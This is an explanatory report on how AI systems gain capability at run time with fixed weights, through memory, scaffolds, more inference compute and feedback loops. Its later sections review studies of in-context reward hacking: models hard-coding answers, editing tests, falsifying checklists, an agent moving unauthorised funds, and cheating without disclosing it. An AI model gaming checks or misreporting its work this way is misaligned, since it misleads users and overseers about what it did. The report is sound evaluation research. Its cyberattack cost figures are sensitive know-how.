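# Risks from AI systems that improve at run time without weight updates

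## What can change while the weights stay fixed

Run-time improvement is a gain in an AI system's performance after release, while people are using it and its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Most of these systems are built on large language models, which take in text and produce more text. Developers train such a model on huge quantities of text, and later on tasks with rewards. At each step, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of weights so that its outputs come closer to the target. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual life of a model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, conversations with users don't change the weights.

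A model's output depends on its context as well as its weights. The context is the text the model reads before it responds, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any pasted documents. Adding a worked example to the context often improves the model's performance on the next problem without changing the weights.

Most current products build more around the model than this. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, so that it can act, read the result and act again. The program that runs the loop is the scaffold, which some writers call a harness. It calls the model, manages the context and executes the model's tool calls. Many scaffolds also keep a memory store, a set of records outside the model that they retrieve into the context in later tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren,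 Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the bare model as stateless, meaning that it carries nothing over from one call to the next, so any continuity an agent has must come from what surrounds the model.

### The formal picture

Call everything outside the weights that shapes the next output the state, and write it z. It includes the context, the memory store, the tools and the scaffold. With the weights held fixed, the model samples its output y, given an input x, from a probability distribution

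p(y | z, x).

An update rule U then takes the old state, the input, the output and some feedback r, and returns a new state:

z′ = U(z, x, y, r).

The feedback might be a failed software test, a user's complaint, a score, or the model's own critique of its work. The notation follows *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues), except that the paper includes the weights in z. This report leaves them out so that run-time change means exactly that z changes and the weights do not. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) has a similar rule, f(Π, τ, r) = Π′, where Π is the whole agent system, including the model, and τ is the record of what it did and observed on a task.

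An update rule can be a few paragraphs of English. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) gives one in full. A prompt instructs a model to read the transcript of a finished task, work out why the attempt succeeded, and extract at most three lessons for similar tasks. Each lesson gets a title, a description of when it applies, and one to three sentences of advice, with no names or values specific to the task. A separate prompt covers failed attempts. Once a system stores those lessons and retrieves them in a later task, they are part of z, even though no training run has taken place.

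If U does nothing, z keeps its starting value and the output distribution depends only on x. Ordinary testing assumes this frozen system, which is the same for every user on every date. Its answers can still vary because sampling is random, so a single changed answer is poor evidence that the state mattered. Testing whether it did requires repeating the request many times under each state and comparing the results.

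### Levels of change

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to track how a system changes throughout its time in use, rather than assess it once before release. To support this, they classify systems by what changes. They use "session" to mean a stretch of interaction within one context window.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Does not apply | Unrelated queries, each answered afresh |
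| In-context | The context | Until the session ends | A chat in which earlier turns affect later answers |
| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, saved skills, files an agent edits |
| Parameter-based | The system's parameters | Across sessions | Weight updates, changes to an agent's architecture |

One system can combine several levels. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* cites the scheme as a way to set milestones for the field. Storage-based change is already a consumer feature. Gangwar (2026) reported in June, in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that revises its stored entries over time, first for paying users in the United States, with free users to follow. Google added a page in November where people can read, correct and delete what its Gemini assistant has stored about them,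 according to WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026).

A persistent update is a change to the state that lasts beyond the session in which it was made. Both surveys make persistence a condition of self-improvement. Gao and colleagues exclude transient instruction-following, and Ren and colleagues exclude the working state that an agent discards at the end of a task. By that standard, a model that works on a problem for an hour instead of a minute has not improved itself. This report still covers that case because the same weights produce better work, and any harm that depends on the quality of the work may grow too.

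The bottom row of the table groups agents that rewrite their own architecture with agents that retrain, because Pacchiardi and colleagues count the connections between models as part of a system's parameters. This grouping makes sense for a tester, who faces a different system from the one released in either case. But a scaffold rewrite leaves the weights unchanged, so this report treats it as run-time change. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe an agent as weights θ and a scaffold Σ, using "scaffold" broadly to include prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and define scaffold improvement as an update to Σ while θ stays constant.

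### One request, three sessions

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "fix the failing payment test" in three sessions, and resets the code to the same version each time. The model's weights are the same in all three.

In the first session, the agent's notes are empty. It runs the test suite, gets dozens of errors, and spends most of its effort discovering that the tests need a running database. Once the database is running, one failure remains, caused by a rounding mistake, and the agent fixes it. Before the session ends, it writes in its notes to start the database first and to ignore the currency test, which fails at random.

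In the second session, the scaffold loads those notes into the context. The agent starts the database at once and finishes much faster. It also saves a script that starts the database and runs every test except the currency one. By the third session, the script is among its tools, so the agent issues one command, makes its fix and reports that all tests pass. This report arrives sooner but is less trustworthy, because the script skips the one test that might have caught an error if the fix broke currency conversion.

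In the notation, z differs in each of the three sessions while x stays the same. The first session made a persistent update to the memory store, and the second made one to the tools. The script is a skill, the field's term for a saved procedure, checklist or piece of code that an agent loads before a task. If someone deleted the notes and the script, the agent would begin a fourth session by searching for the database again.

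Real agents have the same parts. *Agents that remember* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a developer workshop, notes that an agent by default loses what it learned when its session closes, and offers to add persistent memory. The software vendor Tessl describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its own notes in a file named MEMORY.md and reloads them at the start of each session. Instructions written by the user are in a separate file.

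Anthropic also saw the effect of an incorrect note in tests with the video game *Pokémon Red*. According to Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the model recorded a building's position wrongly, then kept getting lost on the way out and running into the same obstacle. An offline review compared the notes with the original log and corrected the file, after which the model reached the next town. This is one anecdote from a developer's own research, but it illustrates how a model can behave differently after an error in z is corrected.

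In a second comparison from the same research, after about ten thousand steps of play, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had filled more than four hundred files with notes and won one badge, while the newer Claude Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. Anthropic attributes the newer model's progress to better note-taking. This comparison is harder to interpret than the first, however, because the two models have different weights and would probably play differently even without notes. The result does suggest that the quality of U depends on the weights when the model itself writes the updates.

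### Where the boundary runs

Three techniques change the weights after release and appear below only for comparison. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen body of data. Online reinforcement learning keeps adjusting the weights according to rewards for the model's latest attempts. Test-time training adjusts them while the model is handling an input. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which compares eight ways of adapting a model, includes a version of test-time training that updates the weights for each input and resets them before the next. This report classifies techniques by which part of the system they change, so that version counts as a weight change even though it happens at run time and is temporary.

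By the same test, a model whose weights are edited falls outside the boundary, because its weights change even without training in the ordinary sense. In November 2026 researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities posted a preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model received its own weights, graded answers to practice problems and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The preprint had not been peer reviewed, and each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that two weeks earlier a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology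 had claimed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra multiplied a small model's maths score about sixfold by adjusting its weights.

A model's cache, which holds intermediate results while the model reads its context, also complicates the distinction between weights and state. Ren and colleagues point out that this cache works much like a set of temporary weight changes, so in-context learning and training may be more similar than their names suggest. But the cache is disposable and the stored weights do not change, so it counts as part of the state.

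### Two questions

It is unclear whether the risks of run-time change are distinct from those of training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical model whose threshold for refusing requests slips over thousands of interactions, because being helpful came to mean saying yes more often. A model that went on training on user approval could slide in the same way. Pacchiardi and colleagues have firmer evidence for the context level, where models already lose accuracy over long contexts and give way to some jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety training. For stored memory, they say only that similar failures are plausible, and most of the analogues they cite come from training. In one, developers rewarded a "Nerdy" personality and the model began to mention goblins more often. Such results cannot establish how a growing file of notes affects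 a model whose weights stay fixed.

An experiment could establish this by holding the weights fixed, letting the state grow through ordinary use, and measuring harmful behaviour before and after. Wiping the state would then show whether it was the cause, since a reset restores the distribution that the evaluators originally tested (though it does not undo anything the agent has already done in the world). The experiment should also include a copy of the same model fine-tuned on the same experience. If that copy fails in the same ways and about as often, the state is a new route to an existing risk. Even then, the two routes might differ in who can trigger the change, because retraining takes a deliberate act by a developer or a user, whereas writing a note takes only a session.

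The other question is whether the improvement is a gain in general capability. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from the particular facts it holds, such as a customer's billing record, and much run-time improvement may consist of gaining such facts. The coding agent above, for example, learned where one project keeps its database. In the research that Portfolio covers, Anthropic had a model build a wiki from about 350,000 internal documents of the software company Stainless, and the model's score on a 25-question test rose from 13% to 48%. One would expect a gain this large from the same reasoning ability with a much better index.

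Testing a system on a sequence of tasks gives better evidence of learning. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates a system's initial ability from what it gains through experience. Each sequence has a hidden structure that only a system with memory can discover, and Asawa describes the measure as whether the first nine problems helped with the tenth. Success on this benchmark shows learning within one domain. Evidence of general improvement would require the gain to carry over to held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in producing it.

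On that point, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports discouraging results for prompts and more hopeful ones for agents, in tests on Qwen3-8B, a small model. A method that rewrites the model's instructions improved performance on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. On chains of tasks where the agent's own actions set up the next step, a running playbook of advice beat the unaided model at every chain length.

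Evaluators can also get the best performance they can from the original model by hand, which is known as elicitation, and compare it with the improved system's performance. If an engineer can write a fixed prompt that brings the original model to the same score, the run-time loop found an ability the model already had at release.

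## Spending more computation on a single task

The simplest way to get better work from a model without changing its weights is to run it for longer. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processing each token takes computation. People therefore measure inference compute, the computation used to run a model, in tokens or money. Allowing a model fifty million tokens instead of one million makes no persistent update, because the scaffold can discard the longer context afterwards.

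A model can spend the extra tokens on reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step joins the context, so later steps can build on it or correct it. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason this way, it published a chart showing that the model's score on a difficult mathematics exam rose as it used more inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay on what scaling inference compute would mean for policy, starts from that chart. Many developers now let users choose how much a model reasons, with settings that run from "none" or "low" to "max".

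### Trying again

Another option is to run the model on the same problem many times, which researchers call repeated sampling. Sampling is random, so the attempts differ. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

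A model with p = 0.02 looks almost useless on a single try. Over 100 tries, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Just 35 tries are enough for slightly better than even odds.

Real gains are smaller because p varies from problem to problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had 0.02% coverage with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. If the model had a 0.02% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, the formula would predict about 86%. Evidently the model had a realistic chance on only a few of the problems. The older Pythia models solved none of them in 10,000 attempts, and more attempts won't help if p is zero.

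To estimate coverage at k attempts, Brown and colleagues generated a larger number of attempts, N, for each problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the N include a correct one. They averaged this chance over problems, and the resulting curves often fitted exp(ak^b), with a and b estimated separately for each model and task. For several models, coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 100 attempts to 1,000 raised coverage about as much as going from 10 to 100.

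The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys" concerns SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. Those models are long obsolete, but the experiment still clearly shows that a weaker model can outperform a stronger one when given more attempts.

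### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the generated answers is correct. Someone still has to identify the correct answer, and much of the apparent gain can be lost at this step.

In 10,000 attempts, the model with p = 0.02 would produce 200 right answers and 9,800 wrong ones. A checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would accept 190 of the right answers and 490 of the wrong ones, so only about 28% of the accepted answers would be right. More sampling doesn't raise that share, so a system that returns the first accepted answer will be right about 28% of the time whether its limit is a thousand attempts or a million. For 90% of the accepted answers to be right, the checker could accept only about 0.2% of the wrong ones. Adding a second checker with the same error rates would raise the share to 88% if the two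 checkers' mistakes were independent. Running the same tests twice doesn't help, because they will miss the same bug both times.

Most practical checkers pass some wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) cites as examples unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as expected, and language models used as judges. For math problems without an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer and scoring answers with a second model. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of one problem set (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The accuracy of the answers these methods picked rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

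Extra computation should help most on tasks where results are easy to check reliably. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, a test suite can catch most broken code, and running an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) shows whether it gets into the target system. An agent can also use these checks during a run to notice a mistake and backtrack.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from being told whether their answers are correct. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They let six models submit answers repeatedly, with and without this feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, resubmission raised the share of runs that reached a right answer by 25.2 percentage points with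 feedback and by 9.3 without it.

Even the smaller figure overstates how well the models did, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right. When they scored only the first or the last submission, results fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### One long run or ten short ones

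A user with a fixed token budget can use it on one long attempt or split it among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs, each a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the share of questions solved from 41.7% to 60.6%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of larger software tasks, the share rose only from 67.3% to 70.1%, and splitting became worthwhile only once the total budget passed about 23 million tokens. A short run can still answer a trivia-like question, but a software run that stops halfway through reading the code has produced nothing to submit.

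Splitting a long run into short ones helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the three newest of the six models solved fewer problems with ten short runs than with one long one, though the comparison covered only twelve problems. Newer models apparently make more progress in a long run, and they lose that progress when they restart from scratch.

A lead agent can also divide a task among several agents that work in parallel. There is little evidence that this helps. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, let their mathematics agent delegate to subagents, even though a scaffold with this feature had done no better than a basic one on an earlier benchmark of open conjectures. They kept the feature in case future models could make better use of it.

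### Keeping track of a long run

A long run eventually fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text that it can read at once. The scaffold usually handles this through compaction, replacing the older part of the record with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens. A poor summary can omit an observation that the model needs later, so performance depends on how the scaffold manages the context as well as on how many tokens the user buys.

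GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large this effect can be. The benchmark is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores under two scaffolds. With the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

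| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

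The better scaffold, the Provider Adapter, also cost less at every setting. Where both scaffolds solved a game at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total. More reasoning per move often reduced the cost too, presumably because a model that works out the rules sooner wastes fewer turns. The Standard run at low effort scored 17.5%, which would have been a poor estimate of Astra's ability, since the same weights reach 98.0% with a different scaffold.

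Press coverage also mixed results from the two scaffolds. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard scaffold. On that scaffold, Astra scored 55 percentage points higher than Sol. Changing the scaffold added another 37 points.

### Open mathematics problems at a fixed price

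ARC Prize's games have known solutions, but Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom tested models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, all posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. This verification is close to a perfect check, so any extra success from more computation is real.

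Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. Astra's run also unintentionally tested a larger budget, because OpenAI had not yet published its prices and the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices instead. Astra's true prices turned out to be about twice as high, so the attempts that hit the limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score because it had gone over the limit.

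Further attempts used larger budgets and altered scaffolds. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures for more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 each. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per resolved conjecture.

The repeated attempts show that p can vary widely between conjectures. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 per attempt, and another in all four attempts. It resolved a third in two of four attempts, and each of the other two in one of three. For 56 of the unresolved conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom completed between two and five attempts each, and all 172 attempts failed. If each attempt had had even a 2% chance of success, the probability that all of them would fail would have been about 3%. Astra's chance per attempt at these budgets was therefore probably very low for most of the list, and a few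 more attempts would probably not have been worth the money.

AI systems have still been able to solve some of the conjectures. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It is unclear how much of that progress came from larger budgets and how much from different weights.

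### Cyberattacks by token budget

The evidence most directly relevant to harm comes from AISI's cybersecurity tests. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

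AISI also expresses the results as a time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's horizon on these tasks rose from around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with 50 million. For the most advanced models, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The measured trend in progress across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

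The longest estimates are uncertain because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Its longest task is twelve hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute keeps the 2.5 million cap because it makes models comparable over time, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The capped figures are useful for following a trend, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker with more money could do.

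A larger test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI found that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving when its 100 million tokens ran out. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version levelled off slightly short of full completion. A real intrusion would be harder, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the agent started with a foothold inside it.

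### Where returns flatten

When performance rises with the logarithm of the budget, returns diminish, because each doubling of the budget adds only as much as the previous doubling did. Some curves also go flat. On HealthBench, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 percentage points, though testers already run that benchmark with large budgets. AISI reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 1 million would have understated what the models can do.

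The model often stops producing new answers before it runs out of tokens. The scaffold in McFadyen's study ended a run after three consecutive submissions gave essentially the same answer, and at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro ended that way. A scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might get further, so a flat curve applies only to the weights and scaffold tested.

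Irregular proposed calculating cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. This figure can help identify when spending more on each attempt is no longer worthwhile. On hard cyber tasks, it first falls as the budget per attempt grows, because very short attempts almost never succeed. It later rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. An attacker could use the same calculation to decide when to abandon a run and start again.

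### One model, many levels of danger

If a model's time horizon is 40 minutes at one budget and 4 hours at another, how dangerous it is depends on the budget as well as the weights. A developer can test the model honestly, find that it fails at serious attacks, and release it to someone who will use twenty times as much computation per attempt. Forethought argues that rules triggered by training computation would therefore miss a smaller model that its users run for a long time.

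Extra computation adds more danger for some tasks than for others because the gains depend on how easily attempts can be checked. An attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the target software, where a failed attempt uses only tokens, so the formula for repeated sampling applies almost directly. Failed attempts against a live network may alert its defenders, who may stop the attacker long before the hundredth try. Repeated sampling should likewise add less to a harmful plan that can be checked only with a slow physical experiment.

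The main counterargument is that the extra computation costs money. In early 2025 Forethought argued that if capability came mainly from heavy use of inference compute, stolen or openly released weights would be less of a threat, because whoever ran them would still have to pay for the computation. It also expected richer users to get better answers, which limits misuse only if the people likely to cause harm have little money.

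For a single attack, measured costs are too low to provide much of that reassurance. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run, an attacker with a 10% chance of success per run could buy 22 runs for $220 and have a 90% chance of at least one success. Falling prices would weaken the barrier further. If success rises with the logarithm of tokens, each halving of the price lets a fixed budget buy twice as many tokens, which raises the success rate by the same amount each time until the curve flattens, without any change to the model's weights.

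Frontier prices don't always fall, though. Astra costs about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these releases closely, lists Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fifty million input tokens alone would cost $500 before any discount. A criminal group with one valuable target could easily afford that, but a hundred thousand attacks of the same size would cost it $50 million. High running costs therefore limit the number of attacks much more than they limit who can mount one.

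## Revising answers against imperfect feedback

Repeated sampling starts every attempt from scratch, but coding agents usually run their code, read the errors and revise. Feedback from a test or a judge changes the state from z_t to z_{t+1} after each round, so each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones.

The update can be simple. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a model short summaries of its earlier attempts, each tagged 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, and prompts it to use them. A model that favours the ideas tagged 1 is searching for high-scoring answers within its context, while its weights stay fixed.

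This search helps the user as long as the feedback measures what the user wants. Some outputs score well but have little real value, such as a program that passes its tests without working. A model that revises its answers to raise the score will sometimes find one. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) explains why the problem can then get worse in a method that keeps high-scoring answers in the context. If the scoring model has a flaw, answers that exploit it stay in the context and lead later answers to exploit it too.

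Researchers call it in-context reward hacking when an AI system raises a measured score at run time, without further training, in ways that cause harm or miss the intended goal.

### Tweets, invoices and essays

The idea of in-context reward hacking comes from *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt. They described two ways it can arise. One is output refinement, in which a model revises its output based on how earlier versions performed. In their experiment, a model revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic as engagement rose.

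The second route, policy refinement, changes what an agent does rather than how it words something. Suppose an agent is paying an invoice and the bank's software returns an error for insufficient funds. The agent might move money from another account that the user never authorised it to touch. The payment would then go through, and the agent would appear to have succeeded because the only feedback it gets is whether there was an error.

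A test on a fixed list of prompts would miss both cases. The first tweet may be mild and the first payment attempt legitimate. The harmful version appears only in response to engagement figures or an error message, which a fixed prompt doesn't supply. Such a test measures behaviour under the starting state z_0, while the harm occurs under some later state z_t.

The tweet experiment used simulated humans and measured toxicity, a side effect, rather than failure at the task. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He He and colleagues, 2024) looked for failure at the task. A model edited 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model, under a different prompt, commented on each version and scored it. Three human annotators graded each essay against the same rubric.

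With GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge's scores climbed and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Jane Pan and colleagues traced the inflation to the history that the author and judge shared. When the same model graded each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so a general preference for model-written prose doesn't explain the inflation. When the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem, and human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. Both models are long out of date, but grading without the history is still a good control because it separates a biased judge from one that the loop has made worse.

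### When the tests are wrong

In software, the feedback usually comes from tests, which can contain mistakes. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how such mistakes affect a correct program. They took 184 programming problems with four visible tests each and made two of the tests wrong by swapping their expected outputs. After each attempt, the model saw the result of one failing visible test and could revise its program, up to eight times. Hidden, correct tests determined whether the program worked.

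Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68.9% of the problems on its first attempt, 60.5% after one revision, and 51.2% after eight. When the tests were correct, its results improved with revision. GPT-5 started at 82.4%, dropped to 71.4% after one revision, then fluctuated and ended at 78.1%. It tended to satisfy the most recent test, so it often undid a bad change once a correct test appeared. An evaluator who scored only first attempts would have reported 68.9% for Claude and missed that its success rate later fell by about a quarter.

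One of the spoiled programs was supposed to check whether a number is prime. The model had already excluded 2 from the primes to satisfy a false test. The next false test expected 0 to count as prime, so the model added a line that returned "true" for 0. Such hard-coding was fairly rare for most of the models Chen and colleagues compared. More often, the revised program solved a different problem from the one specified, an error they call semantic drift. Drift is harder to spot because the new code looks like a genuine attempt at a solution.

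A model that changes a correct program to pass a faulty test may well be sincere. When a program fails a test, the program is usually at fault, and programmers often do what the model does: reread the problem and conclude that they had misunderstood it. "Misplaced trust" describes many of these cases better than "hacking". The user still ends up with a broken program, though, and anyone who can tamper with the tests or the review comments could cause the same damage on purpose.

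### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed *ImpossibleBench* so that misplaced trust in the tests could not excuse a model's cheating. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, and told the models to stop and explain the flaw if they found a flawed test. A correct program fails these tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

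GPT-5 cheated on 76% of a set of realistic software tasks in which one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% of a version in which two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, the rate was 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite an explicit instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. In one solution, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory checks both passed.

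Small changes to the setup greatly changed how often the models cheated. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt that asked it to follow the specification and pass all tests, and 1% of the time under the strict prompt. On the larger tasks, which already used the strict prompt, Zhong and colleagues gave the models a way to quit and ask for human help, and GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

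Newer models differ greatly. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Each model attempted every task under six conditions. They added Gemini and Kimi after the main, preregistered run.

| Model | Episodes with cheating | Cheating episodes in which the agent clearly explained the conflict |
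|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | Does not apply |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | Does not apply |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 (65%) | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 (69%) | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 (69%) | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 (86%) | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 |

These rates are not comparable with GPT-5's 54% or 76%, because Ozer and Nti used simpler tasks and a looser prompt. They told the agents to follow the specification but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, so an honest reader could wonder which mattered more. When they added a short instruction that the specification takes priority and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 episodes. So the percentages partly measure how a model resolves contradictory instructions. Those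 contradictions are less of an excuse for not disclosing the cheating, as the last column shows. Kimi usually told the user what it had done, and Gemini never clearly did.

Asking the models about shortcuts would have given little warning that they would take them. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas it answered, but then took one in 86% of the coding episodes.

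*SpecBench* (2026) uses solvable tasks, which avoids the objection that impossible tasks leave a model little choice and that real tasks are nearly always solvable. Agents see tests of individual features, and hidden tests then check whether the features work together. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was wider for smaller models. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. That is plainly gaming, but ordinary bugs that appear only when features interact can also cause a gap, so *SpecBench* probably counts some incompetence as cheating.

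### A trained habit or an effect of the loop

A hard-coded answer looks the same whether the model learned to cheat in training or started to cheat after three failed attempts. The cause matters because a good test before release should reveal a trained habit but may miss cheating that depends on feedback.

Training can produce the habit. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that were allowed to rewrite the function that tested their code during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Their early rewrites failed because the new tests still contained checks that the models' code couldn't pass. The models then tried to solve the problems, earned little reward, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. A model trained like this may well cheat on its first attempt.

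Comparing a model's attempts with and without feedback, while keeping its weights fixed, shows what the feedback loop adds. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, using a task in which a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to claim work it hadn't done. In 10,000 independent attempts without feedback, gpt-4o-mini never falsified the checklist. When the researchers showed it its reward after each attempt and asked it to reflect and try again if the reward was low, it did so in 2% of runs. Other models reached rates of up to 97% with this feedback.

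More attempts alone can't explain the 2%. Zero cases in 10,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of at most about 0.03% per attempt, at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have only a 0.3% chance of producing at least one case, so the rest must come from the feedback and the reflection. The 2% may not hold for ordinary sessions, because an honest model in this experiment kept getting low rewards and requests to do better until it ran out of attempts.

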